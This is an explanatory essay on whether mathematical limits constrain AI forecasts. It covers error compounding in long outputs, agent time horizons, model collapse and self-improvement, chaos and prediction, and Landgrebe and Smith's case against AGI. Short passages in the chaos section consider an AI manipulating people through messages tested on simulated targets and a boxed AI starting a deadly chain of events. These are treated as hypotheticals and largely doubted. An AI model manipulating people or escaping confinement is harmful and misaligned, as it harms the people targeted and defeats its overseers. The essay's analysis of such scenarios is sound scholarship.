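Hallucination rates differ on other measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, which the company later revised. For ordinary use of ChatGPT with web browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5 percent of the claims made by the "thinking" version of its 2025 model GPT-5 were incorrect, compared with 12.7 percent for the earlier o3. Someone forecasting "hallucination rates below 5 percent" has to specify the test, because rates on some tests are already that low.

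### LeCun's exponential

In talks from 2023 onward LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that models that write one token at a time are doomed. Let *e* be the chance that the next token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If an answer has *n* tokens, the chance that it is still correct at the end is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that a 1,000-token answer (about 750 English words) is correct is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix the problem.

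The formula's conclusion comes from two assumptions other than that the model writes one word at a time. Any way of producing whole documents can also be described as a way of choosing each next word given the ones before it. Kalai and colleagues remark that, in purely statistical terms, writing this way matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

One assumption is that every token carries the same independent risk of error. Suppose instead that one answer in ten is on a subject the model handles poorly, with a 10 percent chance of error per token, and that the rest have no errors. The average error rate is still 1 percent per token, but 90 percent of the model's thousand-token answers are free of errors.

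The other assumption is that no error can be undone. A model can still reach the right answer if it finds and corrects a wrong step. In a small example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one. Software can also do the checking, as Lean does for proofs. The table shows how LeCun's example changes if a checker catches some share of the mistakes and the model fixes them.

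| Mistakes caught and fixed | Remaining error per token | 1,000 tokens all correct | 10,000 tokens all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99% | 90% |

Catching nine mistakes in ten lets a model write about ten times as much with the same reliability, but the chance of success still falls exponentially as the output gets longer. The error rate *e* can change, though, and forecasters can't use LeCun's formula to predict how fast it will fall.

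### How far agents get

The evaluation organization METR has the best-known data on this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on software tasks and estimated each model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's estimate was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and more than ten hours for Opus 4.6 a few months later, though with a very wide margin of error because METR had few tasks that long. In LeCun's terms, *e* halves each time the horizon doubles.

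The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of three-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens and with *e* as the chance of an error the agent doesn't recover from.

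High reliability looks distant in Ord's model. An agent would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as its 50 percent horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, that means tasks of less than a minute. Going from 50 to 99 percent on tasks of a fixed length would take about six doublings of the horizon, which is three and a half years at one doubling every seven months, or two years at one every four months.

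The constant-hazard model fits early results fairly well. It predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes. It fits Opus 4.5 less well, predicting about 93 minutes when METR found 27. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than a constant hazard would predict, given how many long ones it completed. One likely reason is that its failures depended on the kind of task as well as the length, like those of the model that is hopeless on a tenth of its subjects.

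### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested the formula on a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. Apple's researchers had seen reasoning models' accuracy collapse on this disk-moving puzzle. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils the solution. A model that gets one move in 500 wrong, roughly the rate they measured for a small OpenAI model, has less than one chance in 10^900 of finishing correctly on its own.

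The system treated each move as a separate job. For each one, the model received only the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy, and it answered repeatedly until one move was three votes ahead of any other. The system also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more likely to be wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

This matches the arithmetic. If wrong votes are independent, the wrong move gets three votes ahead first about once in 124 million decisions, even if all the wrong votes favor the same move. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is less than 1 percent. This takes a little over three million calls to the model instead of one million. Longer tasks need only a slightly bigger lead, because each vote added to the required lead makes a mistake hundreds of times less likely.

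The puzzle suits this approach unusually well because every position has one best move and the team supplied the strategy. Voting wouldn't help if the model made the same mistake every time. The experiment refutes the claim that a model with a fixed error rate can't carry out a very long task, but it doesn't show that scientific research or running a company can be divided into steps this small.

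### What checking costs

LeCun's argument is still useful for estimating how much extra work errors cause. For example, an agent might do a 1,000-step job with a 1 percent chance of error at each step, while a perfect checker inspects the work at regular intervals and sends the agent back to the last checkpoint if anything is wrong.

| Steps between checks | Chance that a stretch is correct | Expected number of steps to finish |
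|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23 million |
| 100 | 37% | about 2,700 |
| 10 | 90% | about 1,100 |

The job is hopeless if the only check comes at the end, but with a check every 100 steps, it takes less than three times as much work as it would without errors. So the important question about a long task is how soon and how easily someone can detect a mistake. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but a company may not find out for a year that it chose the wrong strategy.

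Results from real work imply shorter horizons than METR's. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If we treat the tasks as three hours long, Ord's model puts the 50 percent horizon at about 1.4 hours in March and 2.7 hours in October. METR had already estimated a horizon of more than ten hours for one model, but METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

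An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time can still save a lot of labor. If a researcher needs 20 minutes to check a result, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, she will spend about 43 minutes reviewing results for each three-hour task completed. With a 25 percent success rate, she will spend 80 minutes. But if the failures cluster on particular tasks, the agent will fail some of them on every attempt, and she will have to do those herself.

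## Learning from one's own output: model collapse and self-improvement

Errors can also build up from one model to the next if each learns from text the previous one wrote. Two opposite forecasts depend on how such training turns out. One is that AI will get worse as its own text fills the web, or will stall when developers run out of human writing. The other is that AI systems will train their own successors and keep improving without human help. Most of the relevant theorems are about closed loops, where each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Applying them to real AI systems requires the bridging premise that real training is also a closed loop.

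### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training data, until models no longer reflect the original source. Its simplest continuous example is a bell curve. Suppose the curve describes people's heights. The first model estimates the mean and variance from 100 real heights and generates 100 artificial ones. The second model is trained only on those artificial heights and generates 100 more, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

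The variance shrinks even though the usual estimate of it is right on average, because the errors multiply. If one estimate is 20 percent too high and the next is 20 percent too low, the variance ends up at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original value. With 100 samples, the variance typically falls by about 1 percent per generation. After 100 generations the standard deviation is typically about 6 centimeters, and after 1,000 it is less than a millimeter, so the heights the model generates are all practically the same.

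When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words of text, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that only counts the words in that sample would then never produce it, and no later model could get it back.

The theorem implies that collapse eventually happens, but the speed depends on the sample size. With a million heights per generation, the loss that took 100 generations would take about a million generations.

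### The experiment and the headlines

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model from Meta, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Each generation then wrote an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next. With no real text kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When each generation also got a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

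On the day the paper appeared, Gizmodo reported that models trained on AI-generated data can "recursively destroy themselves". Scientific American had warned in 2023 that such text becomes poisonous to models "even in small quantities". The experiment doesn't support either description very well. Even the models trained without real text scored much better than the untuned model's 115, and keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the damage. But the paper encouraged some of the alarm by calling the process inevitable even under almost ideal conditions, and by warning that it might become increasingly difficult to train new models without text from before the spread of AI.

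### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed one assumption. Each generation's output joined the existing data, including the original real data, and didn't replace it. They studied a series of linear models, each fitted to noisy outputs of the one before. Earlier work had shown that if the data are replaced, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied by only

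1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/*i*² to the squared error.

The table gives the error relative to the first model. The middle column shows the case where developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
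|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. Their error rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. The stories treated as real data were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Results for image models were less reassuring, because their error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the faces they generated seemed to lose details such as glasses.

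The error in the last column levels off, but it is always higher than the first model's. In this calculation, unfiltered synthetic data do limited harm but never reduce the error, so they can't make up for a shortage of human text.

### What researchers still disagree about

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and three colleagues, seems to reach the opposite result. It proves that collapse generally persists when models train on a mix of real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. But its comparison keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. It also defines "collapse" as doing worse than a model trained only on real data, and a model can be permanently worse in that sense without deteriorating further each generation.

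Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two teams interpreted the same graph differently after an image model's error doubled over five generations and then leveled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that model output replaces all earlier data, since that data remains available after a model is trained. Even with replacement, they estimate from a simple mathematical model that people could train trillions of models on web-scale data before noticing the start of total collapse. They still expect models to lose some rare material, though they don't know how much or how fast.

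Later theorems make the conditions more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero, given standard statistical assumptions and enough samples per generation. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse is arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if everything it learns from traces back to stable sources.

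How quickly the share of real data shrinks can also matter. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyze a model that mixes some of the real distribution into its own at each step, ignoring sampling noise. If the real shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains, because these shares add up to a finite total while the first set grows without limit.

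The forecast of general decline has done badly so far. AI-written text has spread since 2024, yet the leading models have become far more capable. This doesn't show that such text is harmless, because developers filter their data and still have collections from before it was common. Press coverage has also become less pessimistic. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reported research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse.

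### The data-processing inequality

Avoiding collapse is a low bar for a model that is supposed to improve itself. A more general argument that it can't do so starts from the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the training data, and Z the text that a model trained on Y writes. Suppose the data show that a woman was born in June but contain no clue to the day. The model can write a thousand biographies of her, but a successor trained on all of them will still have no evidence of the day.

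Finzi, Qiu and colleagues observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this seems to imply that synthetic data have no value. Zenil and colleagues add that if a successor is trained only to predict its predecessor's output, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Sampling noise may make the successor differ from its predecessor, but nothing in the training objective makes it better.

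Both points are correct, and they rule out one simple route to runaway AI, in which a model keeps gaining knowledge by imitating its own text. Zenil and colleagues' subtitle goes further and claims that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". But they define this so broadly that any neural network qualifies if it builds and tests explicit structures such as programs or equations, and they accept that frontier systems such as Fable and Astra already do some of this. The subtitle is therefore a much weaker forecast than it appears.

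### Experiments, rules and computation

The inequality stops applying once the successor has another source of information about X. If an AI proposes a chemical reaction and a laboratory reports that the reaction failed, the report contains information that wasn't in the training data, even if the model wrote the entire proposal.

Games and proofs are different, because their rules are short and the developers already know them. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, without studying human games. The games' rules and the training method are simple to describe, so by the usual measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues rightly treat this as a defect of the measures. A system with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules alone, but a limited one has to discover good moves by playing. The rules determine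 who won each game, regardless of the model's predictions.

The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain a lot of information about an enemy's plans that nobody can use until someone decrypts them. Decryption adds no information in the inequality's sense, but it may still decide a battle. Zenil and colleagues make the same point with a search problem. If one of 1,024 boxes contains a prize, the full row of boxes determines its position, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who can open only half of the boxes gets 5.5 bits on average, and a learner with more computation can open more of them.

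Training on checkable answers exploits this. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten. A successor that imitates all ten attempts will also succeed about a tenth of the time. If a proof checker or a software test discards the nine failures, the successor imitates only the success and should do better. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that filter their own outputs without such a tool. They found that improvement depends largely on the gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. One version of this gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

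Self-checking can stop helping, however. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a system called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small open model. One part of the system writes math questions, and another answers each question several times. The system then treats the most common answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test questions rose until round 4 and later declined. Majority voting can explain both the rise and the decline, because it reinforces the most common answer whether that answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues' own explanation is that new rounds stopped containing anything new to learn. Their measure of novelty reached zero one round before accuracy peaked.

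A small amount of outside checking may have a large effect. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticized their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change per round fell by 55 percent, and the models mostly reworded their existing work. A single verification step in the third round raised the amount of change again.

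### Can a program recognize its own improvements?

Ramez Naam's argument against an intelligence explosion was about how hard each improvement is to find. Some newer arguments are about whether an AI could recognize one. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a "gate", a program that accepts or rejects each proposed new version of an AI. They proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses the do-the-opposite trick again. A proposed version runs the gate on itself, then works properly if the gate rejects it and fails if the gate accepts it. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it may be wrong a third of the time on each proposal.

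This theorem assumes a fully automatic gate and an exact standard that depends on unlimited program behavior. Moser and colleagues state that it doesn't rule out self-improvement. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of every improvement will never accept a bad one, though it will miss infinitely many good ones. A gate that only compares scores on time-limited tests, for a limited number of proposals, can be perfectly reliable about those scores. They also exempt gates that consult a person, but nobody has shown that people can recognize every improvement either.

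*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about generality. It proves that an agent with limited resources can't in general certify, from the inside, that it or its successor meets a formal definition of AGI, and concludes that plans for self-improvement based on such certification are ill-posed. That conclusion applies only to a system that requires certification. An AI company can release a better model without certifying that it is general, and the paper accepts that an agent can still improve on tasks it can observe.

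Moser and colleagues' most useful result for forecasting is that an AI's test score can rise while it loses abilities, and this result doesn't involve self-reference. Suppose an AI can solve all ten tasks on a test, but too slowly to score any points before time runs out. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can do has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update passed because the test reliably measured how many tasks the AI could do within the time limit, not how many it could do at all. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so the remedy is simple in this case, though it takes longer to run.

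### Where checking is slow

The survey reports a qualitative pattern in which self-improvement tends to be stronger where the available checks are better. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes a stronger law, that self-improvement is possible only in fields where someone can check the results, and that capability determines only whether it is worth doing. Nobody has proved this law, but it fits the record in mathematics, where AI advanced very quickly with the help of proof checkers, and it gives forecasters something to measure.

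The time each round of feedback takes probably matters most. Suppose a field needs 20 rounds of proposing ideas, testing them and learning from the results, with as many tests as necessary running side by side. If a round takes a minute, as it might for software, the whole process takes 20 minutes. With week-long laboratory experiments it takes about five months, and with five-year medical trials it takes a century. Faster thinking shortens only the time between tests. Researchers can replace slow tests with simulations or early signs of success, but then, as in Moser and colleagues' example, the score may improve while the outcome they care about gets worse.

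Some results in AI research are much quicker to check than others. A program can measure within seconds whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a training method works at full scale may take an expensive run lasting weeks. According to the survey, self-improvement cannot yet produce research judgment, such as knowing which questions are worth pursuing. Zenil and colleagues expect open-ended science to be harder than games or proofs, because scientists often have to invent the test as well as the theory. These are reasons to expect AI to improve AI unevenly, and to give longer timelines to fields like medicine than to programming.

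How much longer is uncertain, because a model may carry skills from one field to another. If practice on proofs and programs makes it better at designing experiments, a medical problem that would have taken 20 rounds might take five. Five rounds would still take 25 years with five-year trials, but only five weeks with week-long experiments. None of these theorems covers such transfer, so forecasters have to estimate it from how models trained mainly on checkable work perform elsewhere.

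## Limits on predicting complex systems

Slow experiments limit how fast an AI can learn about the world, but there are some facts about the future it can't predict however long it learns. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless. This limit comes from the system itself, so it applies to people as much as to computers. Some writers conclude that even a superintelligence would be less powerful than many people fear. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further and argue that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. Both conclusions depend on the premise that acting well in the world requires predicting or modeling it accurately.

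### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical starting points grows exponentially on average. An initial error δ becomes about δ × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it is useful until about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurement helps less than one might expect because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, δ. Making δ a thousand times smaller always extends the horizon by about 6.9/λ, however accurate the original measurement was.

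Heninger (2023) worked out an example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper, so λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. In the table, a forecast counts as useless once the error reaches 24 millimeters, roughly the size of a bumper.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces that can be predicted |
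|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.6 |

Each thousandfold improvement adds 4.3 bounces. Even an error the size of an atom grows as large as a bumper in 12.

The weather may be harder to predict than this formula implies. If λ is constant, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes by making the initial error small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some systems with motion on many scales have a fixed prediction horizon, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* calls this chaotic unpredictability in the extreme. A fixed horizon can arise if errors grow faster at smaller scales, so that each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added four days, the second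 two, the third one and so on, the total gain would never reach eight days.

### AI weather forecasts

Selz and Craig write in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that simulations indicate tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Conventional forecasts solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. In December 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its model GenCast had beaten the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97 percent of 1,320 measures at up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre began running an AI model of its own alongside its conventional one in 2025. The gains in accuracy from AI are large, but they come within the two-week limit.

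AI models can forecast well and still be a poor guide to the limit on how far ahead prediction is possible. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* describes an earlier study by Selz and Craig, which found that AI-based forecasting failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small errors. Someone who used such a model to estimate the limit would put it too far in the future.

Machines can predict much further ahead when the system is simpler and the data are cleaner. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 small chaotic systems, and the best made accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ). An error grows by a factor of about 26 billion over that period, so the starting data have to be extremely precise. Data that a computer generates from known equations can be that precise, but a weather station's wind measurements cannot.

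### What chaos implies for advanced AI

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a machine with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that its skill would have a ceiling wherever success depends on predicting a chaotic system. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), a companion page, compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a superintelligence would have little room to do better. Chess has plenty of room, and computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so an AI would have to win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

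Chaos rules out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that kills everyone. Too many of those events are chaotic for anyone to plan the chain. AI Impacts accepts that few people's worries depend on such a story.

Human behavior may also be partly chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments on how the retina responds to a flashing light. Below 9 flashes per second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9, the pattern repeats every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 the response is chaotic. Evidence for the whole brain is less clear, because normal brain activity is hard to distinguish from noise. Where neurons do behave chaotically, the Lyapunov time is typically less than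 a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original.

AI Impacts suggests that people would be harder to manipulate if their brains couldn't be accurately simulated, since an AI couldn't test its messages on a simulation of its target. But con artists manipulate people without such simulations, by starting with what works on most people and adjusting to each reply. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low, though in 2023 it had not yet checked how well the most capable human brainwashers do.

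Chaos could also affect AGI timelines. Some forecasters treat simulating a whole brain as an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, because a complete simulation should be able to do whatever a brain does. Published estimates of the computing power needed range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail the simulation requires. If chaos amplifies events at the scale of single molecules, the requirement could be higher still, or no simulation might be good enough. Heninger and Johnson say that forecasters should therefore give more probability to AGI being extremely hard. That is reasonable for those who relied on the bound, but it matters much less for forecasts based on the progress of systems trained without copying a brain.

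### Learning a system's rules from data

Chaos limits forecasts even when the forecaster knows the rules. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) studies what a learner can find out from data about an unknown rule F, which moves a system from a state *x* to a state F(*x*) at each step.

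They use the Koopman operator K, which describes how measurements change. If *g* is any quantity that one can measure, then

(K*g*)(*x*) = *g*(F(*x*)),

which is the value *g* will have one step later. However complicated F is, K is linear, so its effect on a sum of two measurements is the sum of its effects on each. Researchers can therefore look for patterns that each step simply multiplies by a fixed number. A positive number below 1 means that the pattern fades, and a complex number can mean that it oscillates. The set of such numbers, including those for patterns that hold only approximately, is the spectrum that the learner has to find.

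Colbrook and colleagues studied learning procedures that observe where F sends more and more points, to any desired accuracy, and revise their estimate of the spectrum as data come in. They proved that for certain classes of systems, no such procedure converges to the correct spectrum for every system in the class. One such class consists of continuous, reversible, area-preserving motions of a disk, much like an idealized flow without friction.

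The proof uses an adversary similar to the one in Gold's theorem. At any stage the learner has seen only finitely many points, so the adversary can alter the motion between them in a way that fits all the data but drastically changes the spectrum. When the learner adjusts its estimate, the adversary makes another alteration on a smaller disk. The alterations converge to a single legitimate system on which the learner's estimate never settles. Adding randomness to the procedure doesn't solve the problem, because there will still be some system on which the procedure's chance of converging is 50 percent or less.

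Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, this theorem doesn't require the learner to face patternless worlds. Colbrook and colleagues stress that the failures it proves occur in widely studied classes and are not rare edge cases. But a widely studied class can still consist mostly of easy cases. The theorem proves that every procedure fails on some system in the class, but it doesn't establish how many systems each procedure fails on.

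The same paper proves that learning succeeds under stronger assumptions. If the system preserves area or volume, and the learner knows a bound on how sharply F can vary between nearby states, one algorithm converges for every such system and reports a bound on its own error. If only one of these conditions holds, the learner needs two successive limits. For example, it may have to collect endless observations of a fixed set of quantities before it adds more quantities, because no general rule gives the number of observations each larger set needs. If neither condition holds, it needs three limits. In practice, researchers have to stop each stage early and so lose the guarantee.

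Accepting approximate answers also helps. Even for some very smooth systems, no procedure with a single limit can always determine whether any changing pattern repeats exactly forever, but one can find patterns that hold approximately and bound their error. For example, a pattern that is off by at most 0.001 per step is off by at most about 0.1 after 100 steps.

Colbrook and colleagues used this approach to forecast, from satellite data, where Arctic sea ice would be one to six months ahead. At every lead time beyond one month, their method was more accurate than both IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a conventional model from the European Centre. It trains on a laptop in under a second, whereas IceNet has 44 million adjustable weights and takes more than a day to train on a graphics chip.

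The Russian news site SecurityLab covered the paper in July 2026 under a headline saying that scientists had found proof that AI will never solve some problems. The article was more careful. It said the work doesn't prove that this is why chatbots make things up, a connection that Colbrook and colleagues had only suggested. But it also said that in extreme cases an algorithm can guess right only about half the time. The 50 percent in the theorem is the chance that a randomized procedure ever settles on the right spectrum of the hardest systems, not the accuracy of forecasts. Forecasts can be excellent even for a system whose full spectrum nobody knows.

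The limit also applies to human scientists, although the headline makes it sound specific to AI. The proof covers any method that bases each answer on a finite number of measurements, including theirs.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI

Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Smith's university promoted it in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), which said that AI would not surpass human intelligence, "not by 2025, not ever". The first half of that is an ordinary forecast, but "not ever" requires an argument about every machine that anyone could build. Their argument has three premises:

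1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings.
2. To build a machine that matches it, engineers would need a mathematical model good enough to emulate that system.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists the seven features that the book gives. A complex system changes its own boundaries and elements, has parts that interact in different ways, combines several physical forces, runs on an outside supply of energy and depends on its context. It is also chaotic and non-ergodic.

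Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make non-ergodicity the formal core of their case. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average amount of money across all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the typical player has 52 cents.

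They say that this simple case doesn't generalize to real complex systems. But the case does show that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. A non-ergodic process can even be perfectly predictable. Suppose that half the coins in a bag always land heads and the other half always land tails, and someone draws one coin and flips it forever. The first flip is enough to predict all the others, yet the process is non-ergodic because the share of heads is 100 percent or zero for that coin but 50 percent across the whole bag.

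The stronger part of their argument is about change. Machine learning fits a model to past data, and the usual guarantees assume that future data will come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance. They are right about the guarantees, but a model can still succeed without one, just as a doctor can successfully treat a patient unlike any she has seen.

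### Their replies on physics and benchmarks

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. They reply that the second claim, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is a conjecture. Even if it is true, simulating a particular brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They also reject an appeal to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. That theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and it assumes there is one fixed function to approximate.

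These are good replies to anyone who says that physics or approximation theory *proves* that AGI is achievable. They don't prove that AGI is impossible, because they address only those two arguments. Landgrebe and Smith add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one run of an unpredictable system. But a person's life is also one run of such a system, and a simulated mind that soon diverged from the original could be just as intelligent.

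Another objection is that AI systems already do well on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the tests are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with code that was not public, came out, leading models scored about 23 percent on it. Similar models scored more than 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

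Memorized solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible. But they predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Six weeks after the date on their essay, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, which was in nobody's training material. They could answer that mathematics, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules. That would narrow their claim to open-ended settings, and it would need evidence from those settings.

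### Does a machine have to model the whole person?

Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behavior needs the entire system to function, and point out that drugs that disrupt only part of the brain impair thinking. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but a different kind of machine may not need the same ones, just as an airplane can fly without the feathers a bird needs.

Simon distinguishes between two kinds of emulation, copying a particular system exactly and building one that behaves like others of its kind. Meteorologists can't model a particular hurricane well enough to predict its landfall to the minute, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Chaos may prevent anyone from copying a particular person's mind exactly, which matters to people who hope to upload their own, but AGI requires only some system with human-level intelligence. Simon also doubts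 that complexity is beyond computers, since the training of a neural network already has several of the seven features.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the book promises a mathematical impossibility but gives no proof like the one for the halting problem. The book shows at most that no *known* mathematics can fully model complex systems, and its claim that none ever will rests partly on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also questions the book's claim that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, so a more sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

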